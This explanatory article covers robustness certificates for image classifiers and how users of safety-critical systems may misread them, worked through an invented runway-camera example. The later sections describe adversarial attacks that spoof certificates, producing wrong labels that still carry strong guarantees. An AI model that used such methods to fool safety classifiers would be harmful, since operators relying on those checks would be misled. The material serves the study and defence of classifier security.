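# False assurance from certified robustness: how users of safety-critical AI misread narrow guarantees

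## What robustness certificates are and why their authors warned about them

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an AI model's output will stay the same under a precisely defined set of changes to its input. Researchers developed these guarantees mostly for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, after they found that alterations too small for a person to notice could make a model give a wrong answer. A certificate covers one model and one kind of change, up to a stated size, and does not show that the original answer was right. Several researchers who work on certificates have written that they worry people who run high-stakes systems will take a certificate to mean more than it does, for instance that the system is correct, secure, or able to survive any fault. Over-trust is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and false assurance is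 over-trust that comes from reading a guarantee as broader than it is.

### Adversarial examples and an invented runway camera

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, so perturbing an image means slightly raising or lowering some of those numbers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, describes perturbations that are invisible on a display, or inaudible through a loudspeaker, but still change a classifier's answer or make an object detector put its box in the wrong place. Such perturbations take little computation to find but, when small, seldom arise by chance, so researchers speak of "attacks" even when nobody means any harm. The weakness has persisted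 through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled current commercial vision models with techniques about a decade old.

At a remote tower, controllers direct an airfield's traffic from another location, watching camera images instead of looking out of a window. Suppose a supplier has added a model that labels the runway "clear" or "occupied" in each video frame. An adversarial example would be a frame that shows an aircraft on the runway but has been altered, too slightly for the controller to notice, so that the model labels it "clear".

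Three parties have a stake in this imaginary system. The controller operates it, and may weigh the label beside the video when deciding whether an aircraft can land. The deployer is the organisation that runs the tower and put the system into service, probably on the strength of the supplier's documents. The regulator decides whether the deployer may use it. People in aviation often call the regulator's decision "certification", so it can be confused with a robustness certificate. A robustness certificate is the result of a calculation about a model, whereas regulatory approval is an authority's judgement about a product or service.

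### Why tests gave way to proofs

A claim that a model resists attack must specify which attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this specification a threat model. It states the conditions under which a defence should be secure and the precise guarantees the defence provides, and it usually sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper insists on a threat model because scientific claims must be falsifiable, and a bare claim that a model "is robust" is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivially easy to refute. In a threat model for the invented runway camera, the adversary might want a false "clear", know everything about the model, and be able to change the brightness of each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. That threat model doesn't cover someone throwing a tarpaulin over a parked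 vehicle, even if the tarpaulin confuses the camera.

The obvious way to test a defence against a given threat model is to attack it and count the failures. Researchers did this for years, but new attacks kept defeating defences that had passed earlier tests. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes one example. Early attacks altered an image in a single step, and defenders responded by training models on attacked images. Attackers then took many smaller steps. Defenders next tried defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and attackers broke that too.

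Researchers have repeatedly broken such defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described ways round a further group of defences and urged defenders to try adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A good test score may therefore reflect the tester's failure to find the right attack as much as the strength of the model.

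Athalye and colleagues had argued that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Experiments cannot establish that. In the invented runway frame, with a million pixels and five permitted values for nearly every one of them, there are far too many possible perturbations to test. A certificate covers them all at once by proving that none of them changes the label. Some methods prove this outright. Others, such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, give a guarantee that holds with a set statistical confidence. Either way, the guarantee applies however clever the attacker is, so long as the attack stays within the threat model. In this sense, the 2023 paper *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a defence of the field, presents certification as an end to the "cat-and-mouse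 game", and its case seems sound within that limit. It describes resistance to small perturbations as a minimal requirement for security-critical use, a modest claim that leaves room for many other requirements.

A network can withstand strong attacks even when its robustness can rarely be proved. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares a network trained on attacked images with one trained to make such proofs succeed. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and let each pixel value change by up to 2/255 of its range. Under a strong battery of attacks, the first network classified 73% of test images correctly, but the researchers could prove it would do so under any change of that size for only 1.2% of the 500 images they checked. For roughly seven images in ten, then, the attacks caused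 no error but the verifier could not rule one out. The second network scored slightly lower under attack, at 71%, but its certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct answer and a proof at that size of change, was 64%. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 82% against 88%.

A missing certificate does not show that a model is fragile. Even a network built for certification leaves many images uncertified. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small, bounded perturbations as "largely unsolved" and calls it a "toy" problem.

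### The warning of 2020

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) contains the clearest early statement of how a certificate might mislead its users. The paper, by six researchers at MIT and IBM, enlarges the region around an input within which randomized smoothing can guarantee an unchanged answer. Earlier methods used only how strongly the model's answers on noisy copies of the input agreed, while the new one also uses how quickly that agreement changes as the input moves. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It is almost entirely mathematics, but it closes with a page on social consequences because NeurIPS that year required every submission to discuss them, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts the history of that rule.

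Mohapatra and colleagues begin that page by hoping that guarantees will lead to wider adoption of deep learning, give people "some improved sense of security" and relieve them of long, tiring work such as video surveillance. They then call progress in certification a "double-edged sword". People who adopt it without paying close attention to the guarantees provided "and most importantly those NOT provided" may believe that current systems are ready for deployment. Doubts about robustness are among the main obstacles to using deep learning in self-driving cars and air traffic control, so a partial guarantee could lead to wide and premature adoption there.

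The paper next addresses developers and users. It acknowledges that a guarantee does not mean that anyone understands the model or that it is completely safe to deploy, and safe adoption, in its view, is still quite far off. Robustness alone would not be enough, because models also lack fairness, explainability and any guarantee of accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those on which the model was trained and tested. The paper says these problems "MUST" be solved first. Its last example is an air traffic control model that might behave extremely badly in a situation absent from its training, while the guarantee leads an inexperienced user, unfamiliar with the "subtle mathematical intricacies" of threat models, to believe that the system is "completely fault-tolerant".

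Fault tolerance is a whole system's ability to keep working safely when parts of it fail. In the invented tower, it might mean that a frozen camera sets off an alarm and a second camera takes over. A robustness certificate guarantees only that a model in working order would give slightly different images the same label, so it has no bearing on such failures. Suppose the video feed freezes on a picture of an empty runway and an aircraft then taxis on. The model keeps receiving an ordinary image of an empty runway and keeps returning "clear", and that wrong answer may well have an excellent and valid certificate.

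A user can come to believe in fault tolerance by confusing robustness with accuracy, familiar conditions with new ones, or one threat model with all of them. Mohapatra and colleagues discuss the confusion with accuracy at most length. "Robustness and accuracy are indeed two disjoint concepts", they write, and a prediction can be highly robust and consistently incorrect. Neither property implies the other, though "disjoint" is a little strong, since plenty of answers are both robust and right. Brau and colleagues say more exactly that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. If the invented camera system overlooks a maintenance truck and reports "clear", its certificate establishes that it would make the same mistake on every image in that neighbourhood.

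A certificate also doesn't show that a model works in conditions it wasn't trained on. Suppose the supplier trained the runway model on footage from spring and summer, and then it snows. The certification procedure may still return a certificate for a snowy frame, because it compares the frame only with slightly altered versions of itself. It doesn't test whether the model learned what a vehicle looks like under snow. Good certified accuracy in the supplier's tests gives a deployer useful evidence about images like the test images, but no guarantee about snowy ones.

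Only the parenthesis about "intricacies" addresses the confusion between threat models, which may be the hardest for an outsider to spot. Certificates measure the size of a perturbation with a formula called an ℓp norm, and different norms rank the same changes differently. If the invented frame is black and white with a million pixels, one change might dim every pixel by 2 steps and another might brighten a single pixel by 200. The ℓ∞ norm records the largest change to any one value, so by that measure the bright dot is a hundred times bigger than the dimming. By the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the dimming is ten times bigger than the dot, because a million small changes add up. Of these two changes, a certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2 steps therefore covers only the dimming, while an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 500 steps covers only the dot. A brochure could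 describe a system with either certificate as "certified robust".

Mohapatra and colleagues observed that a classifier with the best guarantees under one norm may do poorly under another, and they tried, partly for this reason, to design a method that serves several norms at once. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) warns more plainly that users may take a verified output to cover a broader range of perturbations than the single norm that was checked.

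Mohapatra and colleagues are warning about what users might conclude from a certificate. They report no incident in which a controller or anyone else misread one, and they did not study users. Their experiments measured certified accuracy on standard collections of photographs, and they mention air traffic control only as an example of a setting where mistakes would be grave. Their research makes them a good source on what a certificate leaves out, but their view of how an inexperienced user would read one is an educated guess. They also addressed the warning to the "developer and user readers" of a technical paper, who probably include few working controllers.

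Other specialists have made similar guesses. In its "Broader Impact" section, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) warns that practitioners could easily misuse randomized smoothing and come away with a "false sense of security", in part because a gap remains between its theoretical guarantees and robustness in practice. Cullen and colleagues went further in 2025 and suggested that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater". *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020), however, foresees no negative effects on society in its own "Broader Impact" section, because its framework is mathematically rigorous and "thus would never fail". That is defensible as a remark about a theorem, but a deployer choosing a runway camera could easily take it to mean that the camera would never fail.

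## How a certificate is calculated and what it states

A certificate guarantees only what its underlying theorem states, and that depends on how the certificate was calculated. For image classifiers, researchers mainly use randomized smoothing, bound propagation or Lipschitz bounds. Randomized smoothing works with almost any network and handles large photographs best, so it is probably the method deployers will encounter most often.

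### Randomized smoothing step by step

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. The method starts with an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier from it. For each image, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier would most often give to randomly corrupted copies of that image. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

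Suppose the supplier of the invented runway camera wants a certificate for one frame of an empty runway. The computer makes thousands of copies of the frame and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, changing every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, σ (sigma), measures the strength of the noise. Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, and a person would see the runway through thick static. The base classifier labels every copy, and each label counts as one vote.

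Cohen and colleagues count the votes in two batches. They use the first batch, of 100 copies, to pick the leading label, and the second, usually of 100,000, to measure how far it leads. The second batch has to be fresh because a label chosen for doing well in a small sample tends to look stronger in that sample than it is.

Even 100,000 votes are only a sample. The theorem uses the true vote shares, which the labels would get over infinitely many noisy copies, so the computer substitutes cautious estimates. pA is a lower confidence bound on the leading label's share, and pB is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share. If the base classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "clear", a standard statistical formula puts the true share for "clear" at 0.90 or more with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the failure probability, α (alpha). The runway model has only two labels,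 so the share for "occupied" is then at most 0.10. If pA is 0.5 or lower, the procedure abstains and returns neither a label nor a radius.

With more than two labels, pB can be set in more than one way. Cohen and colleagues use 1 − pA, as if every vote that might not belong to the leader went to a single rival. Under this method, a label with 45% of the votes gets no certificate even if its nearest rival has only 5%, though it would get one if the computer bounded the two shares separately. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the options on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Separate bounds did better for large perturbations, and 1 − pA did better for small ones. Two suppliers could therefore report different radii for the same model and the same votes.

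The certified radius r then comes from one line:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ (phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve that lies below z, where z is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to a number of standard deviations. Ninety per cent of the area lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. For the invented frame, multiplying the difference between these values, 2.56, by half of σ, 0.25, gives a radius of about 0.64.

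This 0.64 is an ℓ2 distance on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 163 steps on the 0 to 255 scale used earlier. The certificate covers a change of just under 163 steps to one pixel, or of 16 steps to each of a hundred pixels. It doesn't cover the bright dot of 200 steps described earlier.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. The noise is much broader than the shift, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all the base classifiers that fit the vote shares, the winning label would lose votes fastest with one whose boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's push. Even with that classifier, a push of 0.32 would leave "clear" with 74% of the votes in the runway example. At 0.64 its share would fall to 50%, and the guarantee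 ends there.

They also proved that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the vote shares alone. A real network's decision boundary is unlikely to be in the worst possible place, so its answer may well stay the same under somewhat larger changes to the input.

A supplier who wants a bigger radius can add more noise, but this makes the classifier less accurate. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Drawing more copies doesn't reduce accuracy, but it increases the radius only slowly. If all copies were classified as "clear", the radius for the runway frame would be 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

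### The sentence a certificate supports

For the invented frame, the whole calculation supports one sentence:

> The procedure certified that the smoothed model, with σ = 0.5, gives the label "clear" to this frame and to every image less than 0.64 away from it in ℓ2 distance. The probability that the procedure issues a false certificate is at most 0.001.

The figure of 0.001 is the maximum chance that unlucky noise samples will produce a false certificate. It is not the chance that the runway is occupied or that an attack will succeed. The limit applies to each certificate separately, so if the tower certified one frame every second, or 86,400 a day, the guarantee would allow an average of up to 86 false certificates a day. The real number would probably be much lower, because an unlucky count usually inflates the radius only a little and the model's answer may hold beyond the radius.

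Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute, and they add that lowering this rate takes many more noisy copies. They seem to overstate the increase. When all the copies agree, cutting the rate (α) from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that their results barely depended on α. At one in a million runs, a false certificate may well be among the smaller risks of a working camera system.

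The words "smoothed model" matter more in practice. Labelling thousands of noisy copies is slow, so a supplier might be tempted to run the base classifier, which has no certificate, on the tower's live video while quoting certificates for the smoothed model.

Even a supplier who runs the smoothed model has to estimate its answer from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues provide a quicker procedure for this, which returns a label without a radius and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close to even, making the procedure abstain most of the time. In the invented tower, an attacker who could not change a certified "occupied" to "clear" might still leave the controller with no label.

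Finally, each certificate covers only one frame, so the next frame needs its own. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a good graphics card. In that time, a camera that takes 25 frames a second would have recorded 2,750 more. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) cuts the time to 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, but its comparison also includes a method that takes 52 minutes per image.

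### Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods

Bound propagation calculates the range of scores a network could produce, without random sampling. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the computer replaces each pixel value with a range. If the threat model lets every pixel change by 2 steps, a pixel with the value 120 becomes "118 to 122". The computer then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce. A unit that subtracts a pixel of 98 to 102 from the pixel of 118 to 122 could produce anything from 16 to 24. At the last layer, this gives a range for the "clear" score and another for the "occupied" score. If the lowest possible "clear" score is above the highest possible "occupied" score, it is certain that no permitted change can alter the label.

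The ranges tend to come out too wide. Suppose two units each copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges as independent and gives a range of −4 to 4. This extra width can build up through the layers until the two final ranges overlap and the proof fails, even if no adversarial example exists. A related technique, convex relaxation, uses sloping bounds that usually fit more tightly.

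Cullen and colleagues explain that developers must train a network specially to keep its bounds tight, that only some designs are suitable, and that the time and memory required rule out complex networks and high-dimensional data. A runway frame with a million pixels would probably be too large unless the supplier shrank it first.

Lipschitz methods limit how fast a network's output can change. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving the input by some distance can move the output by at most K times that distance. Suppose the runway model has a K of 1 and produces one score, positive for "clear" and negative for "occupied". A frame that scores 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.3, because no smaller change to the frame could bring the score down to zero. With more labels, the calculation uses the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top label's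 score minus the highest score among the others.

It is hard to find a K that is both small and valid. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit, but often one too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a change give a K of 1,024, which makes the certified radius very small. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch a change. Hu and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which rotate data without stretching it, and have scaled this kind of network to two billion parameters. Once such a network is built, calculating a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once on the image, as Brau and colleagues note.

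A Lipschitz certificate is certain, like one from bound propagation, and the method also allows a guarantee about all inputs at once. Because K holds everywhere, a developer can have the model abstain whenever its margin is too small. Cullen and colleagues explain that any two inputs within a chosen distance of each other then get the same label, unless the model abstains on at least one of them. Randomized smoothing and bound propagation give a separate result for each image. The wider guarantee is worth less than it may seem, because a model that always abstained would satisfy it.

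The methods differ in how much computation they need and how much they restrict the network's design. Smoothing needs thousands of runs for every certificate, and usually a network trained on noisy images, but it barely restricts the design. Bound propagation restricts the design and takes a lot of computation for large networks. Lipschitz certificates take almost no computation once the network is trained, but they require design restrictions that reduce accuracy. The most accurate ImageNet model in *LipNeXt* classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, while recent smoothed classifiers reach almost 80%.

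### From single certificates to certified accuracy

Each certificate covers a single input, so published work reports certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that get both the correct label and a certified radius of at least a chosen size. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* notes that "certified defence" can mean this kind of evaluation, a training method, or a live check in which the model abstains whenever it cannot certify its answer. A deployer who reads "certified" in a brochure might well assume that the model performs the live check when the supplier only ran the evaluation.

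Certified accuracy depends heavily on the radius. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but only 12% at 3.0. The two figures come from different models, because Cohen and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius. The model behind the 12% classified only 44% of unaltered images correctly. Hu and colleagues also trained separate models for their two ImageNet radii. A reader who combines the best figures for different radii is therefore crediting one model with results that came from several.

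Certified accuracy groups together all the frames that don't count towards it, whatever the reason. Suppose the invented camera has a certified accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.5 on 1,000 test frames. The other 300 frames might all be labelled correctly but certified only to a radius of 0.4. They might instead all be abstentions, or all be wrong labels, some of them certified. The consequences for a controller would be very different in each case, but the certified accuracy would still be 70%.

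The choice of test images matters just as much. Smoothing is so slow that researchers usually certify only 500 photographs, about 1% of ImageNet's validation set, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points. A bigger sample doesn't help if it has the wrong mix of images. If 970 of the 1,000 runway frames showed an empty runway, a model that always answered "clear" would have a certified accuracy of 97% at any radius.

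### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The figures below are the highest recent ones based on actual noisy votes or strict bounds. All use the ℓ2 norm. The radius of 0.14 is 36/255, a value commonly used for Lipschitz methods.

| Test images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | certain | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | 99.9% confidence | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
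| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.0% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | 99.9% confidence | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 51.2% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | certain | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | certain | Hu and colleagues |
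| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | 99.9% confidence | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |

The 74% figure comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, and train the classifier on copies that the cleaning has distorted badly. They ran the certification on only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the margin of error is nearly nine points either way. The 64.0% from the other smoothing method is more precise because it is based on 500 photographs. Both results clearly improve on the 49% of 2019.

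On CIFAR-10, progress at a radius of 0.5 is harder to see. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison, SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, scores 63.4%, slightly ahead of their own method. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* lists SmoothAdv at 54.0% for the same images and radius, presumably because the two comparisons used differently trained versions. This nine-point gap for a single method is a good reason not to read much into small differences between rows.

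Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report a much higher 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. Their method takes 0.7 seconds per image, against 9.8 for standard smoothing, because it runs the network once, estimates mathematically how noise would spread through it, and draws simulated votes from that estimate instead of collecting real ones. The confidence bound accounts for chance in the simulated draw but not for error in the estimate. Lin and colleagues prove that the final step of the approximation is close when the spread in the network's scores is small, but they don't correct the radius for the remaining error.

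Their own results suggest that the error may be large. They used a network trained without noisy images. When they applied standard smoothing, with real votes, to a network also trained without them, it classified only 8.4% of images correctly, about as well as guessing among ten categories. The simulated votes gave 85.4%. If both figures describe the same kind of network under the same noise, the simulated votes predict the real ones poorly, and the 81.1% should not count as certified accuracy in the usual sense. The comparison also lists 78.4% at this radius for UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise. That figure may not be directly comparable either, because asymmetric noise can produce a stretched region instead of a ball.

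Results for the ℓ∞ norm should be ranked separately. The 64% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 described earlier, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, was for changes of up to 2/255 to every pixel value. That figure is close to the 62.8% in the table but covers a smaller set of perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 2/255 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers every such change, along with larger changes to a few values that the ℓ∞ certificate does not cover.

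## Why a certified answer can still be wrong

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance from an image to the nearest image that the model would label differently. The calculation starts from the image the model receives and uses neither the true label nor any record of earlier changes to the image. A certificate can therefore be valid even if an attacker has already altered the image, or if the model gives the same wrong label to every image within the radius.

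### A classifier that ignores the image

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues call this problem the paradox of "detection without distinction". Their Theorem 1 states that a certificate for an input does not establish that the input is free of adversarial manipulation. They illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75.

The smoothing formula gives this classifier a respectable certified radius of about 0.34 for every input. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.674, so the difference is 1.35, which is then multiplied by half of σ, with σ = 0.5. In the invented runway system, the equivalent would be a base classifier that ignores the frame and answers "clear" at random three times in four. An empty runway, an occupied runway, a tampered frame and pure static would all be labeled "clear" with a radius of 0.34. Each certificate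 would be true, since no change to the frame can alter the label, but the radius would be the same for every frame, so it couldn't help a controller tell one frame from another.

Nobody would knowingly buy such a system, and a test on labelled images would expose it if enough of them showed an occupied runway. But since a useless classifier can receive certificates, a certificate alone is no evidence that an answer is right. Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, but calculating it requires true labels, which nobody in the tower supplies for live frames.

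A model of this kind can score well even on a measure that includes correctness. Researchers often report the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as zero and averages the radii over all the test images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same class can make this average arbitrarily high, given enough noisy copies of each image. They compare it with a far better model on a test set split evenly between two classes. The better model classifies every image correctly, as well as 90% of each image's noisy copies. With σ = 1 and 50 copies per image, the constant classifier averages 0.565 and the better model 0.544. The better model is slightly ahead at 100 copies, but behind from 200 onward. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would average about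 1.9, while the better model could never exceed 1.28.

The average behaves like this because the radius grows very fast as the vote nears unanimity. With σ = 1, raising the leading label's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it from nothing to 76%. A developer who wants a high average therefore does best by raising the vote share on easy images and neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that, compared with plain training on noisy images, the leading training methods lower the vote share for the correct label on hard images. They then set a record average on CIFAR-10 with a few simple changes to plain training, including discarding the hard images. For a runway camera, the hard images might well be those with a small or unusual vehicle.

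### Unfamiliar vehicles

Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical runway camera trained its model on footage of aircraft, fire engines and maintenance trucks. The airfield then buys a low, flat, grey inspection robot, which stops in the middle of the runway. The model wrongly gives the frame a certified label of "clear".

The robot makes the frame an out-of-distribution input. The model must give one of two labels to every image, including images unlike anything in its training. In the formal account of classification in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the true labelling can include a "garbage class" for images that fit no category, but the classifier has no such option. According to the paper, training and test data are also often a cleaned-up subset of natural inputs, which leaves out many images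 that people can easily label.

Training puts the boundary between "clear" and "occupied" in a sensible place near the training images. Elsewhere its position is a by-product of training, so an unfamiliar frame may be far from the boundary but on the wrong side of it. If the model learned to associate "occupied" with tall, bright shapes, nothing about a flat grey robot would lead it to that label. Smoothing could make the problem worse, because heavy noise would hide the robot, and noisy copies of this frame would look much like noisy copies of an empty runway. If "clear" won as many votes as it did for the empty frame, the radius would be the same 0.64.

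Other unfamiliar frames will fall close to the boundary and get a tiny radius or an abstention, so a live certificate might catch some errors, but it can't be relied on to catch most of them. With 100 noisy copies, the quick prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues was right on 65% of ImageNet images. It abstained on 12% and mislabeled the remaining 23% or so, even though these were ordinary test photographs. Since that procedure gives no radius, we can't tell from these figures how many of the wrong answers would have been certified. A separate check would be needed to warn that a frame looks unfamiliar.

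### Guarantees that cover a real change

A certificate can also guarantee a wrong answer. Every input within the certified radius gets the same label, which is desirable only if all those inputs should have the same label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn some digits into others. They altered 100 test images within that limit, trying to change which digit a person would see, and asked people to label the results. The network's labels matched theirs on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The network's certificates were all valid, so it kept its original label even when the alteration had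 turned the image into a different digit.

For photographs of large objects, today's radii are too small for this to happen. In an example from the same paper, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, whereas published ImageNet certificates rarely exceed a radius of 3. A runway camera may be more at risk, because the object that matters can be tiny. Suppose a distant vehicle covers 25 pixels of the invented black-and-white frame and differs from the tarmac by 0.1 in brightness. Adding it to a picture of an empty runway is an ℓ2 change of 0.5. That is within the empty frame's certified radius of 0.64, so the model is guaranteed to report "clear" with the vehicle there. A larger certified radius would guarantee that the model also misses larger vehicles.

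*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which defends certification, proves that certified accuracy is the minimum accuracy a model can have under any attack within the norm bound. The proof assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the certified neighbourhood of every ordinary input, and that assumption fails here. It is reasonable for classifying cats and dogs at small radii, but a deployer of a runway camera would have to check it against the smallest object the camera is supposed to find.

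### Spoofed certificates

An attacker can produce a certified mistake on purpose. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes a "Shadow Attack" designed to make natural-looking images that get the wrong label and a strong certificate for it. Ordinary attacks keep the perturbation small by an ℓp norm and usually stop just past the decision boundary, where noisy copies of the image get different labels and the certificate is weak or missing. The Shadow Attack allows a large perturbation but keeps it smooth, without dramatic colour shifts, so that it resembles a change in lighting. The altered image ends up far from the boundary, surrounded by images with the same wrong label, so the certificate correctly guarantees that small changes won't alter the label even though the label is wrong.

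On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for natural images. Attacked images also had the larger mean radius at the other three noise levels. Ranking these images by radius would therefore have favoured the attacked ones. On ImageNet the result depended on the noise level. The two means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but attacked images averaged 0.38 against 0.61 for natural images at σ = 0.5, and 0.64 against 1.04 at σ = 1.0. The paper describes the spoofed radii as larger on average across models and noise levels, but its ImageNet figures contradict this. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of 999 target labels on ImageNet, to save computation, so trying more labels might have produced larger radii.

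Bound propagation has the same weakness as smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified by bound propagation on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 to every value. For the larger networks, an average of 29% of natural images were correctly labelled and certified, while 33% of attacked images were wrongly labelled and certified.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, showed that the perturbation need not be so large. Their attack concentrates its changes on the parts of the image that most affect the model's prediction. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed it by an ℓ2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label, while the new attack changed it by 4 and obtained 1.23. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, 1.23 is the largest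 radius the formula can give, so the model probably gave every noisy copy the wrong label. A distance of 4 spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would change each value by less than 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, though this attack makes bigger changes in fewer places.

The experiments used 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each setting and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, including the noise level. In the hardest test, the attacker had to obtain a certificate for a wrong label chosen in advance. Against a smoothed group of three networks at σ = 0.25, the new attack did this for over 80% of images, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. The new attack did worse at higher noise levels. When any wrong label would do, the reported success rates were close to 100%. However, under the definition in the appendix, an attack succeeds whenever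 the defence stops certifying the original label, so some of those successes may be abstentions, where the defence gives no answer. In one setting, with a single smoothed network and the smallest permitted change, the attack made the defence abstain on 84% of attacked images.

Vo and colleagues also asked online workers to compare images from the two attacks, and between 58% and 74% picked the new attack's image as the more natural. That is an improvement on the Shadow Attack, but a person might still notice the alteration. The workers also judged still images, whereas a controller would be watching live video.

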